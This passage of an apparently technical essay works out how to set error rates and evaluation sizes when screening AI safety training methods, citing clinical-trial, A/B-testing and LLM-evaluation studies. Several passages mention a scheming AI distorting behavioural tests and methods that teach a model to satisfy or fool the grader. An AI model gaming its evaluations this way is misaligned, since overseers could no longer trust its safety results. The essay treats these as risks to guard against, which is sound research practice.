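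Premise 3 is also doubtful. It treats a false negative as a delay, which assumes another workable scheme will turn up in time. If few schemes work, rejecting one could leave developers with nothing adequate when they build AGI, which would lead to catastrophe as well.

Worley's own paper contains a case like this, about whether researchers should assume that an AGI will have a mind. Assuming that it won't carries less risk of a false positive, because schemes that work only on algorithms and behaviour don't depend on the answer. But Worley expects those schemes to fail, because optimising for a measure of alignment makes the measure diverge from actual alignment. Worley therefore recommends assuming a conscious AGI and accepting more false positives. The conclusion depends heavily on the condition "all else equal".

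Worley's position is strongest if errors that pass early can survive to deployment. The 2.5% chance applies only if a useless method that passed the screen by luck needs fresh luck to pass again. Some useless methods will pass for reasons that persist in later tests. Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical work but warns that an AI that is *scheming*, or covertly seeking power, could distort the evidence from behavioural tests. More mundanely, a method may teach the model to please the grader.

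Suppose 3 of the 32 useless methods do this, and lower the measured score by as much as a useful method would. If both tests use the same grader, about 2.5 of the 3 will pass the loose screen and the confirmatory test, compared with about 0.15 of the other 29. A stricter screen is a bad remedy for this serious problem. Lowering the screen's alpha to 0.05 would still let 1.9 of the 3 through both tests, and it would remove useful methods at the same rate. The team needs a confirmatory test whose weaknesses differ from the screen's. If it can't build one, or if it will deploy whatever passes the screen, Worley's argument applies to the screen too.

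### Two opposite verdicts from oncology

Cancer statisticians have disagreed about whether a false negative or a false positive is worse in a phase II trial. In 1996, Kramar and colleagues wrote that the false negative "is often considered" less important. It misses a chance to study a potentially useful treatment but saves money, whereas a false positive wastes money and gives more patients an ineffective drug. In 2020, Qin, Wu and colleagues called the false negative more serious because a rejected drug may never get another chance (*Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials*).

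Neither paper estimates the costs. The 1996 judgement makes sense if the next trial is large and burdensome and other promising drugs are waiting to be tested. The 2020 judgement depends on rejection being permanent and on the drug being hard to replace. Trial designers also seem to have kept the older practice despite the change of opinion, since beta is at least as large as alpha in every design that Qin and colleagues examine.

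The 1996 reasoning is much weaker for training methods, because a confirmatory test exposes no patients to an ineffective drug. The 2020 reasoning applies mainly to teams that never retest the methods they drop.

### Pricing both errors in confirmatory tests

To compare the two errors, the team can express both in units of one confirmatory test:

1. **Price the test.** In the example it costs $4,000, which counts as 1.
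2. **Value a useful method.** Ask how many confirmatory tests the team would give up to have one more proven method in use for a year. Suppose the answer is 10.
3. **Add up a false positive.** The wasted test costs 1. The delay of 2.9 method-weeks costs about 0.5. If relying on a useless method would cost 20, a 2.5% chance of doing so adds another 0.5. The total is about 2.
4. **Add up a false negative.** Losing 8 months of a method worth 10 a year, with a 90% chance that it would have passed confirmation, costs about 6.2. Subtract 1.5 for the test and the delay that the team avoided, which leaves 4.7. If the team publishes the result, add the expected loss to others.
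5. **Check for a replacement.** If the team can easily get more candidates of the same quality, the cost of a false negative can't be much more than the price of finding another.

The value in step 2 is a guess, and so is the cost of relying on a useless method, so the team should repeat the sum with higher and lower figures. The cost of a false negative varies enormously with the circumstances:

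| Situation | Cost of a false negative, in confirmatory tests |
|---|---|
| A close substitute is on the shortlist, so the method adds only 2 a year | −0.3 |
| More candidates of the same quality are available, at a 20% base rate | 0.6 |
| No replacement, but a 10% chance of a retry each month | 4.7 |
| The only method of its kind, worth 30 a year, and nobody retries it | 25.5 |

The negative figure means the team was better off not testing a near-duplicate. If each false positive uses up 2 confirmatory tests, the 4.8 extra useless methods that pass the looser screen use up nearly 10, and the team recovers 1.6 useful methods. Moving from an alpha of 0.05 to 0.20 is therefore worthwhile only if a false negative is worse than losing about 6 confirmatory tests.

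## Choosing the two error rates

With the losses worked out above (4.7 confirmatory tests for a false negative and 2 for a false positive), raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.20 isn't worthwhile. But 0.05 isn't necessarily the best alpha either, because the team can set the pass mark anywhere. A short formula gives the best pass mark.

### The best pass mark

The expected loss per candidate is

L = (1 − b)·α·C_keep + b·β·C_drop

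b is the base rate, C_keep is the cost of keeping a useless method, and C_drop is the cost of dropping a useful one. The first term is the chance that a candidate is useless, times the chance that a useless method passes, times the cost of keeping it. The second term is the corresponding product for useful methods that fail.

The team controls only the pass mark. Let c be the pass mark in standard errors, and let d be the true benefit of a useful method in the same units, which is 8/3.6, or about 2.2. Measured improvements scatter around 0 for useless methods and around d for useful ones. If the team raises c slightly, it saves the cost of the useless methods that would have just passed, and it loses the useful methods that now just fail. At the best pass mark the saving and the loss are equal:

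(1 − b)·C_keep·φ(c) = b·C_drop·φ(c − d)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Since φ(c − d)/φ(c) equals e^(cd − d²/2), taking logarithms gives

c = d/2 + ln[(1 − b)C_keep / (b·C_drop)] / d

The first term, d/2, is halfway between the average useless method and the average useful one, which is 4 points in the example. The second term moves the mark up if useless methods are common or keeping one is a serious mistake, and down if useful methods are common or discarding one is a serious mistake. The more precise the evaluation, the less this adjustment matters.

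With the values of C_keep and C_drop above, the fraction inside the logarithm is (0.8 × 2)/(0.2 × 4.7), or 1.7. This gives c = 1.34, a pass mark of 4.9 points. More simply, the rule is to keep a candidate if its chance of being useful, given its score, is above C_keep/(C_keep + C_drop), which is 30% here.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the results for the 40 candidates fit in a small table:

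| C_drop / C_keep | Pass mark (points) | Best alpha | Beta | Useful methods kept (of 8) | Useless methods kept (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 2.35 (the prices above) | 4.9 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

An alpha of 0.05 is best when the ratio is about 1.2. If the only harm from a false positive is a wasted confirmatory test, a team that uses 0.05 values a useful method at about 1.2 confirmatory tests, which is very low given that the team built the screen to find useful methods.

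Comparing only 0.05 and 0.20 can mislead. The break-even point of 6 confirmatory tests assumed that a false positive uses up 2, so an alpha of 0.20 is better than 0.05 if losing a useful method is at least about three times as bad as keeping a useless one. At exactly that ratio, though, the best alpha is 0.11.

The results are very different for the other situations considered earlier. If the team can easily find another candidate of the same quality, the ratio is 0.3 and the best alpha is 0.01, at which more than half of the useful methods fail. If the method is the only one of its kind, the ratio is about 13 and the best alpha is 0.28. For the near-duplicate, C_drop was negative, so the formula has no solution.

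The best alpha also depends on the size of the evaluation. With a cost ratio of 5, it is 0.36 for 50 prompts per model, 0.16 for 200 and 0.02 for 800. Beta falls as well, from 0.23 to 0.12 to 0.01. A team that always uses an alpha of 0.05 is therefore too strict with 50 or 200 prompts and too lax with 800.

### What other fields have done with this idea

The loss formula is standard decision theory, and several groups have tried to get scientists to use it. In 2012, Mudge, Baker, Edge and Houlahan proposed that researchers choose the alpha that minimises the combined rate of both errors, rather than fixing alpha at 0.05 and accepting whatever beta results (Lakens, 2019).

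*Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) describes software that does the calculation. The paper's main example is an experiment with 64 people in each of two groups and a true effect of half a standard deviation. With a two-sided alpha of 0.05, its power is 80%. If researchers ran 2,000 such experiments and the effect existed in half of them, they would make 50 false-positive and 200 false-negative errors. Raising alpha to 0.10 cuts beta to 0.12 and reduces the total from 250 errors to 222, with no extra participants.

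The best alpha depends heavily on how bad each error is and how likely the effect is to exist. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the best alpha in the same experiment is 0.033. If the errors are equally bad but the effect is four times as likely to exist as not, it is 0.25. Lakens and Maier trace the usual pairing of 5% and 20% to a proposal by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as four times as bad as a false negative. Few people who use those rates would defend that ratio for a first screen.

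Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, also let researchers choose the sample size. Their imaginary research field has 10,000 participants to divide among its studies, so it can run fewer studies if each one is larger. A true positive adds 1 to the payoff and a false positive subtracts 1. With a medium-sized effect and a base rate of 10%, an alpha of 0.005 with 135 participants per study gives a higher payoff than an alpha of 0.05 at any sample size. At a base rate of 15%, the best choice is 0.05 with 70 participants per study. Across a wider range of penalties, 0.005 is better below a base rate of roughly 10% and 0.05 is better above roughly 40%. In between, the better alpha depends on the penalty for a false positive.

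Miller and Ulrich were responding to a dispute over which alpha to use. In 2018, Benjamin and 71 co-authors had proposed 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, partly because most new hypotheses are false. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify your alpha* that no single level suits all of science and that researchers should justify the one they use. They added that moving from 0.05 to 0.005 at 80% power requires 88% more participants in a one-sided comparison of two groups.

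Benjamin's 0.005 proposal is compatible with loose screens, even though both are about the first test of a new idea. In Benjamin's setting, a pass leads to a published discovery that other people will build on, while in a screen it leads to another test. The low base rate is a reason for strictness in both settings, but a false positive in a screen does little harm, which can outweigh that reason.

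Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best alpha for drug trials from the harm that each disease does. They got 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective therapy, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual standard is 2.5% for both. The later version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, under the same title, gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These alphas are for approving a drug, with no further trial to catch mistakes, so a loose alpha can be right even for a final decision if doing nothing is harmful enough.

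### Guessed inputs

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the inputs. Miller and Ulrich informally asked colleagues how bad a false positive is, and their answers differed by a factor of 100. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, suggests that this is why few researchers use optimal alphas. Aisbett also cites Mayo and Morey's deeper objection that a base rate is a share of some group of hypotheses, and any hypothesis belongs to many groups. It is unclear whether a team should count all alignment methods, only its own, or only those that change the training data. Lakens and colleagues raise the same objection to the base rate behind the 0.005 proposal.

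Aisbett's example shows how much the best alpha can depend on the share of drugs that are worthwhile. A Covid antiviral costs $707 per patient and a hospital stay costs $40,000, so the drug pays for itself if it lowers the risk of hospitalisation by about 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 patients per group and a true reduction of 5 points, the best alpha is 0.13 if half of such drugs are worthwhile and 0.03 if a tenth are. When Aisbett let the true effects vary continuously instead of taking one of two values, the best alpha ranged from 0.06 to 0.36.

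For a screen, this objection is weaker than it looks. The reference class is fairly natural, since the team can count the candidates that it has put through the same screen. Miller and Ulrich give a way to estimate the base rate from past results. If s is the share of candidates that passed, then

b = (s − α)/(1 − β − α)

In the standing example, 7.3 of the 40 candidates pass on average, which is 18%. The formula gives (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.71 − 0.05), or 20%, which is the correct base rate. The estimate from a single screen is rough, and would fall between 13% and 27% in about two screens out of three. Methods with middling benefits will push the estimate up, because they pass more often than useless ones. A few rounds of screening, combined with the results of confirmatory tests, should still distinguish a base rate of 5% from one of 30%.

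That is about as much precision as the team needs. The next table gives the best alpha for the same 200-prompt evaluation under different guesses:

| Base rate | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 2.35 | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

(An alpha above 0.5 means passing some methods that scored slightly worse than the baseline. This makes sense if half of the candidates work and losing one is a disaster.)

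The conventional 0.05 is close to the best choice in only a few of these cells, mostly where useful methods are rare. A team that uses it by default is still guessing, because 0.05 is right only for particular base rates and particular judgments about how much each kind of error matters, which the team hasn't examined. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) notes that clinical trial researchers who distrust prior information already use it to plan their sample sizes. The screening team also used prior information when it chose 8 points as the smallest effect worth finding.

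Miller and Ulrich recommend "what if" calculations like the ones in the table, and compare them to economic forecasts and climate models, which are useful despite uncertain inputs. Aisbett prefers to avoid the optimisation and test at several alphas at once, attaching a bolder action to each stricter level. If the cost ratio is the same at every level, the expected cost is a weighted average of the costs of the separate tests, so it is never the lowest or the highest of those costs. A screening team could send methods that pass at 0.05 straight to a confirmatory test and queue those that pass only at 0.20, to be tested if there is money left. In the standing example, the queue would hold 6.4 methods, of which 1.6 are useful.

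Bartoš and Maier argue that lowering alpha reduces the share of positive results that are false more efficiently than raising power does. This is a good reason for a strict alpha in a journal, whose readers have to rely on the results as published. A screen doesn't need to minimise that share. With a cost ratio of 5, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the share of useless methods on the shortlist from 22% to 47% but still cuts the team's total loss by a quarter.

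### A freely chosen alpha

If researchers can choose alpha, they could raise it after seeing the results so that a method they favour passes. A team that would accept any argument for a level up to 0.20 has an actual alpha of 0.20, whatever level it reports.

Lakens and colleagues propose justifying alpha before collecting any data, and ideally having other researchers review the justification at that stage. Benning (2018), in *How to justify your alpha*, sets out the steps in a sensible order: the goals of the study and the smallest effect of interest, then alpha, then beta, then any correction for multiple comparisons. For a screen, the justification needs about a page, covering how serious each type of error would be, the assumed base rate, the pass mark and the date.

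Miller and Ulrich think people such as journal editors and funders should estimate how harmful each type of error would be, since researchers may have an interest in a particular result. Inside a team, the person who invented a candidate shouldn't decide how harmful it would be to lose it. Applying one pass mark to all 40 candidates leaves less room for this favouritism than a single study does, provided that nobody grants exceptions.

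### Why online companies get 0.45

The most lenient recommendations come from companies that run A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its website to some users at random and the old version to the rest, then compares the results. Many companies adopt a new feature if the P-value for this comparison is below 0.05.

Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, asked what threshold for adopting new features would have earned eBay the most money. They used the results of its 2016 experiments to estimate how the true effects on revenue were distributed. The estimated effects centred almost exactly on zero (−0.02%), with a few much larger ones in both directions. For an experiment with a typical standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the best rule was to adopt any feature that appeared to raise revenue by more than 0.04%, which corresponds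 to a one-tailed P-value of 0.45.

eBay gains or loses a feature's true effect only if it adopts the feature, so it should adopt any feature whose expected effect is positive. When the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the measurement has variance σ², the best cut-off for the measured effect is −μσ²/τ². If the average true effect is zero, the cut-off is zero and the P-value threshold is 0.5.

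Goldberg and Johndrow also suggest why eBay may have kept the 0.05 threshold. Teams often modified failed features and retested them, and 99% of features had nine tests or fewer. Dividing a threshold of 0.45 by nine gives 0.05. They consider this calculation weak because it relies on the error-rate reasoning they wanted to replace. When they instead modelled repeated tests by pooling all the data on a feature, the best threshold was 0.46.

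Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, reached similar conclusions with data from Netflix. In one of their simulations, requiring P < 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the available gains. They also proved that, for a test of a given size, a P-value cut-off can give exactly the same decisions as the Bayesian rule of adopting a feature if its expected value, given the data, is positive. This is because a better measured result always means a higher expected value and a lower P-value. Such a cut-off exists for any distribution of true effects, as long as larger effects are always better. A company can therefore keep using P-values, and a screening team can likewise express its best pass mark as an alpha.

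A threshold of 0.45 seems too lax for the team's screen. The eBay model assumes that adopting a feature costs nothing beyond its effect on revenue, but every method that passes a screen uses up a confirmatory test. If the team applied the model literally, it would keep all 40 candidates, since 8 of them help and none does harm.

Sudijono and colleagues calculated how large such a cost would have to be to make 0.05 the best threshold at Netflix. For one group of experiments, it was roughly a year's work by several engineers or data scientists per feature, which they consider realistic for some ideas but not for others. A $4,000 confirmatory test costs far less, but the comparison is limited because the value of a safety method is on a very different scale.

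As a test gets larger, the best alpha rises towards 0.5 in the Netflix calculations but falls towards zero in the screen. This is because Netflix benefits from even a tiny improvement, which a large test can detect, while a screening team doesn't want to use a confirmatory test on one. The team's pass mark therefore stays well above zero, and a larger evaluation makes a useless method less likely to reach it.

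Another assumption is that gains and losses are equally important. If a feature costs Netflix a little revenue, another feature can make up for it. Sudijono and colleagues found that 0.05 would be the best threshold for a company that weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. They consider this unusually cautious, and for a streaming service it is. But a weight of 60 doesn't seem excessive for a developer deciding whether to rely on a safeguard in a widely used model, because the safeguard's failure could cause harm that no number of small improvements would offset.

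The online models also assume that the metric measures what matters. Revenue is a reasonable measure of what eBay wants, although Sudijono and colleagues warn that short-term metrics can mislead. A drop in harmful answers on 200 prompts is a less reliable measure of safety, since a training method may teach the model to satisfy the grader or may damage behaviour that nobody tested. Most false positives at Netflix have effects close to zero, but some in safety training could do considerable harm.

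Finally, eBay and Netflix can estimate the distribution of true effects from their many past experiments, but a new safety team has no such record. Sudijono and colleagues find that, without any past data, adopting everything with a positive result minimises the worst-case loss relative to perfect knowledge. This again ignores costs.

The online results therefore support a loose alpha for screening but not for deployment. Sudijono and colleagues make a similar distinction, suggesting that a company could adopt features on weak evidence but build new ideas only on results that have met a stricter standard.

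### When proposers react to the threshold

So far, the choice of alpha has not affected which methods the team screens. It may do so if other people decide which methods to submit. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that announces an alpha and companies that respond to it. Each company knows how good its product is and decides whether to apply for approval and how large a trial to run. It pays a fixed cost plus a cost per participant, and earns revenue only if the regulator approves the product.

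A product that is no better than the existing ones passes with probability alpha. Applying is therefore profitable for its maker only if alpha times the revenue from passing exceeds the cost of the smallest permitted trial and its associated expenses. The critical alpha is that total cost divided by the revenue. Below it, companies with ineffective products don't apply, so there are no false positives. Lowering alpha further can only discourage or reject effective products, so the best alpha is never below the critical one.

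Hossain and colleagues put rough public figures for drug development into the model. The usual threshold of 0.05 was close to the critical value for a drug with typical revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the critical value was between 0.1 and 0.2, so that threshold may keep effective but less profitable drugs off the market.

Suppose a safety team invites outside researchers to submit training methods. Preparing a submission takes a researcher two days, and having a method pass is worth 20 days of work to them. The critical alpha is 2/20, or 0.10, and a stricter screen would only discourage researchers with useful methods. This assumes researchers know whether their methods work, which is much less plausible here than for a company at the end of a drug's development.

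In the model, the critical alpha is close to zero when submitting a method requires almost no resources, so no realistic threshold will deter useless methods. This applies to AI agents that can propose hundreds of methods overnight, unless someone limits how many they may submit. Raising alpha may then attract more weak candidates and lower the base rate. If raising it from 0.05 to 0.20 brought in another 40 useless methods and no useful ones, the team would keep 12.8 more useless methods, compared with 4.8 more if submissions stayed the same. The change would be worthwhile only if a false negative were at least about eight times as bad as a false positive, rather than three times.

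Hossain and colleagues also found that a looser alpha can raise the false-negative rate among the products that companies submit, because more companies with slightly better products apply and those products often fail. The overall false-negative rate still falls, since those products would not have been submitted under the stricter threshold. A team that looks only at its own rejections could conclude that relaxing the screen had made it worse.

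### Defaults for a team that cannot estimate its costs

Some teams won't be able to put even a rough price on the two errors. They can instead ask how much they stand to lose by choosing the wrong alpha. For the 40 candidates, the next table gives the loss beyond what the best alpha would have cost, counted in false positives:

| C_drop / C_keep | Alpha 0.05 | Alpha 0.10 | Alpha 0.20 | Alpha 0.30 |
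|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 2.35 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 31.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The mistakes are lopsided. A team that uses 0.20 when it should have been strict wastes a few confirmatory tests, whereas one that uses 0.05 when useful methods are precious can lose the equivalent of 31 false positives. This suggests the following defaults, all one-sided:

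- If a pass leads only to a confirmatory test and the team has no idea of the cost ratio, use an alpha of 0.20. With 200 prompts per model, beta is then about 0.09.
- If the team is fairly sure that losing a useful method is no more than five times as bad as keeping a useless one, use 0.10. Confirmatory tests that are slow or expensive point the same way.
- If only about one candidate in 20 is useful, use 0.05 unless a useful method would be very hard to replace. With two useful methods among the 40 and a cost ratio of 5, an alpha of 0.05 is almost exactly right, and 0.20 wastes the equivalent of 3.7 false positives.
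- If the team will rely on whatever passes, use 0.025 or less, and treat the test as confirmatory in every other respect too.

The team should then check beta, the chance that a useful method fails the screen. If beta is still above about 0.10 at an alpha of 0.20, raising alpha further is usually a poor remedy. With 50 prompts per model, for example, getting beta down to 0.10 takes an alpha of about 0.57, which would pass more than half of the useless methods, so that team needs a less noisy evaluation.

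## How noisy a small evaluation is and how large to make it

Adding prompts to an evaluation reduces only some of its noise. The standard error of 3.6 points for the 40 candidates includes variation in which prompts the team wrote and which answers the models happened to give. It doesn't include grading mistakes or the variation between models trained with the same recipe.

### What each addition reduces

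Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts. Some prompts elicit harmful answers more easily than others, so the score depends on which prompts are in the evaluation. A model may also answer the same prompt harmfully once and harmlessly the next time. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance is

(σ²_prompt + σ²_answer/K) / n

For yes-or-no marks, the two σ² terms add up to p(1 − p), so the simpler formula used so far is correct when K is 1.

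Training adds more terms. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two designs of AI agent in small grid worlds, with 30 training seeds for each, and separates the effects of the seed, the map and chance. With prompts in place of maps, the variance of a method's average score over R training runs is

σ²_run/R + σ²_prompt/n + σ²_run×prompt/(Rn) + σ²_answer/(RnK)

The third term is there because one run may handle a particular prompt better than another run does.

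| The team adds | Noise that shrinks | Noise that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Choice of prompts, random answers | Differences between training runs |
| Answers per prompt | Random answers | Choice of prompts, differences between runs |
| Training runs | Differences between runs, random answers | Choice of prompts |

None of these additions corrects a grader that consistently makes the same mistake. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues more generally that researchers can reduce the effects of fixed choices, such as the scoring method and the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), only by repeating the evaluation with different choices.

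Random answers are a problem in safety evaluations. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped between repeated runs at a mean rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Miller advises against using temperature 0 to reduce this randomness unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is still 1/4, but the team can no longer reduce any of it by repeating the questions.

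Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a model's answers fully repeatable. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same untrained model 200 maths problems twice at temperature 0, and the verdict changed on 7.5% of them. Most of the changes came from the way servers process requests in batches. When they sent the problems one at a time, 2% of verdicts still changed.

The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. If the team wrote 20 templates and made ten versions of each, answers to versions of the same template will tend to be similar. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation within a template. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 1.9, so 200 prompts give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The correction can be much larger.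 On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

### Scoring both models on the same prompts

The team has so far given each model its own 200 prompts, which is wasteful. If both models answer the same prompts, an unusually provocative set raises both scores and leaves the difference nearly unchanged. A *paired comparison* analyses the difference prompt by prompt, and its standard error is

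√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

where ρ is now the correlation between the two models' marks. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.6 to 2.6 points. At an alpha of 0.05 the pass mark drops from 6.0 to 4.3 points, and power rises from 71% to about 92%. Without pairing, the team would need about 390 prompts per model to do as well.

In this example, about 18 of the 200 prompts elicit a harmful answer from both models, 22 only from the baseline and 6 only from the trained model. The comparison depends on the 28 prompts where the models differ.

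A correlation of 0.5 seems realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The evaluations Wang describes mostly test abilities such as coding and maths, so a safety team should check the figure on its own data. A candidate method and its baseline start from the same model, which should raise the correlation.

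Wang also found that after pairing, randomness in the models' answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Sampling several answers per question therefore helps more in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired difference between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

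Miller has a similar calculation for 198 questions, in which going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (There is a slip in the arithmetic. Miller puts the variance that remains after pairing at 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, and the correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

If randomness in the answers accounts for a third of each model's variance in the screen, collecting four answers per prompt would cut the paired standard error from 2.6 to 1.9 points. Collecting the same number of answers from 800 different prompts would cut it to 1.3 points. New prompts are better if the team can get them, and repeated answers are a fallback when good prompts are hard to write.

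### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The baseline's true rate of 20% then appears as 22%, and the trained model's 12% appears as 15.2%, so the measured benefit shrinks from 8 points to 6.8. In the unpaired screen at an alpha of 0.05, power falls from 71% to 54%, and the team needs about 310 prompts per model to restore it to 71%.

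A grader may also give the same answer different scores from one call to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had language models score the same answers repeatedly and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise between calls. This noise is probably larger for scores on a scale than for yes-or-no marks, but extra prompts or repeated grading will average it out in either case.

Neither will fix a grader's consistent bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, systematic differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score. This matters less for a screen that compares two models, because a grader that is equally harsh on both doesn't change the difference between their scores.

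The bias doesn't cancel if the training changes how often the grader is wrong. For example, a method might leave the model as harmful as before but make its harmful answers more polite, so that the grader catches only 70% of them. The model would then appear to have improved by 4 points. At a nominal alpha of 0.05, the method would pass 26% of the time with 200 prompts per model and 94% of the time with 2,000, because the larger evaluation measures the spurious improvement more precisely.

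The remedy is to have people label some of the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small labelled set to test whether a single model's failure rate is below some limit t. They first estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR, the share of bad answers it catches) and false positive rate (FPR, the share of good answers it flags). A true failure rate of t should then appear as

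m = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · t

The model passes if its measured rate is far enough below m. The required margin is a multiple of

√[m(1 − m)/N + t² · TPR(1 − TPR)/h₁ + (1 − t)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/h₀]

where N is the number of answers the judge marked, and h₁ and h₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people labelled. The last two terms are the price of not knowing exactly how good the judge is.

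The human labels can account for most of the noise in the corrected estimate. Suppose the grader above is used when the harm rate is at a limit of 20%, with 10,000 judge-marked answers and 100 human labels, 20 of them for harmful answers. The standard error of the estimated harm rate is then 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the human labels. Using the 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 4.0 points, so the judge still helps. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge can also be so poor that the team does better using only the human labels.

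To catch a method that misleads the grader, the team has to estimate the grader's error rates separately for the baseline and the trained model. With 20 harmful answers from each, the difference between a 90% and a 70% catch rate has a standard error of 12 points. Getting that below 6 takes about 100 answers from each. Labelling that many is too much work for 40 candidates, but a team could manage it for the few that pass.

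### The training run as the unit

A claim that a training method works is about the models the method tends to produce. One training run gives a sample of one such model, no matter how many prompts the team tests it on.

Suppose that scores from the same recipe vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the team trains one model with the method and one without it. The standard error of the difference is then

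√(3.6² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 6.7 points

The team still uses its 6.0-point pass mark because its error bars reflect only the prompts and answers, and leave out seed noise (the variation between training runs). A useless method therefore passes about 19% of the time, even though the nominal alpha is 0.05. If the team sets the pass mark to give a true alpha of 0.20, power is about 64%, compared with 91% if there were no seed noise. With three training runs each for the method and the baseline, power rises to about 79%.

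Adding prompts can't substitute for adding runs. With one run per arm, power would be only 72% even with unlimited prompts. Pairing also loses most of its benefit, raising power only from 64% to 67%.

| Standard deviation between seeds | True alpha when the nominal one is 0.05 | Power at a true alpha of 0.20, one run per arm | Three runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.05 | 91% | 91% |
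| 1 point | 0.06 | 89% | 90% |
| 2 points | 0.10 | 81% | 88% |
| 4 points | 0.19 | 64% | 79% |

These figures assume that the team also trains the baseline, for example on the same data without the safety examples. If the baseline is a model the team never retrains, only one arm has seed noise, and a standard deviation of 4 points raises the true alpha to 0.13.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models on ordinary instruction data, which tends to weaken their safety training. They repeated each recipe with five seeds and scored every model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The gap between the highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point gap suggests that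 seed noise has a standard deviation of about 4 points. That estimate is probably towards the high end, because it comes from the most extreme case and includes some randomness in the answers.

Other measurements of noise are lower. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, reports results from three seeds for its own method and a rival one. Its standard deviations for safety scores range from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. On one set of attacks the two methods differ by 12.8 points, which is too much for variation between seeds to explain. On XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, they differ by 0.03 points, which *DACE* treats as noise.

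*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models with three safety recipes, using two seeds for each. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest differed by up to 8.0 points. Seed noise in one measure therefore doesn't reliably predict seed noise in another, even for the same models.

Seeds can also change a study's conclusion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples (here, insecure code) makes a model misbehave more widely. Of the eleven open models with results for two seeds, three showed a significant effect under one seed but not the other. This count slightly overstates the disagreement, since one of the nonsignificant results had P = 0.051.

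Noise can be far worse outside safety. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs of one recipe scored 75%, 31% and 69% on a maths test. The spread between runs was roughly fifty times the spread from resampling one model's answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling. That study reran an unchanged recipe to measure how much scores vary between runs, and any safety team could do the same.

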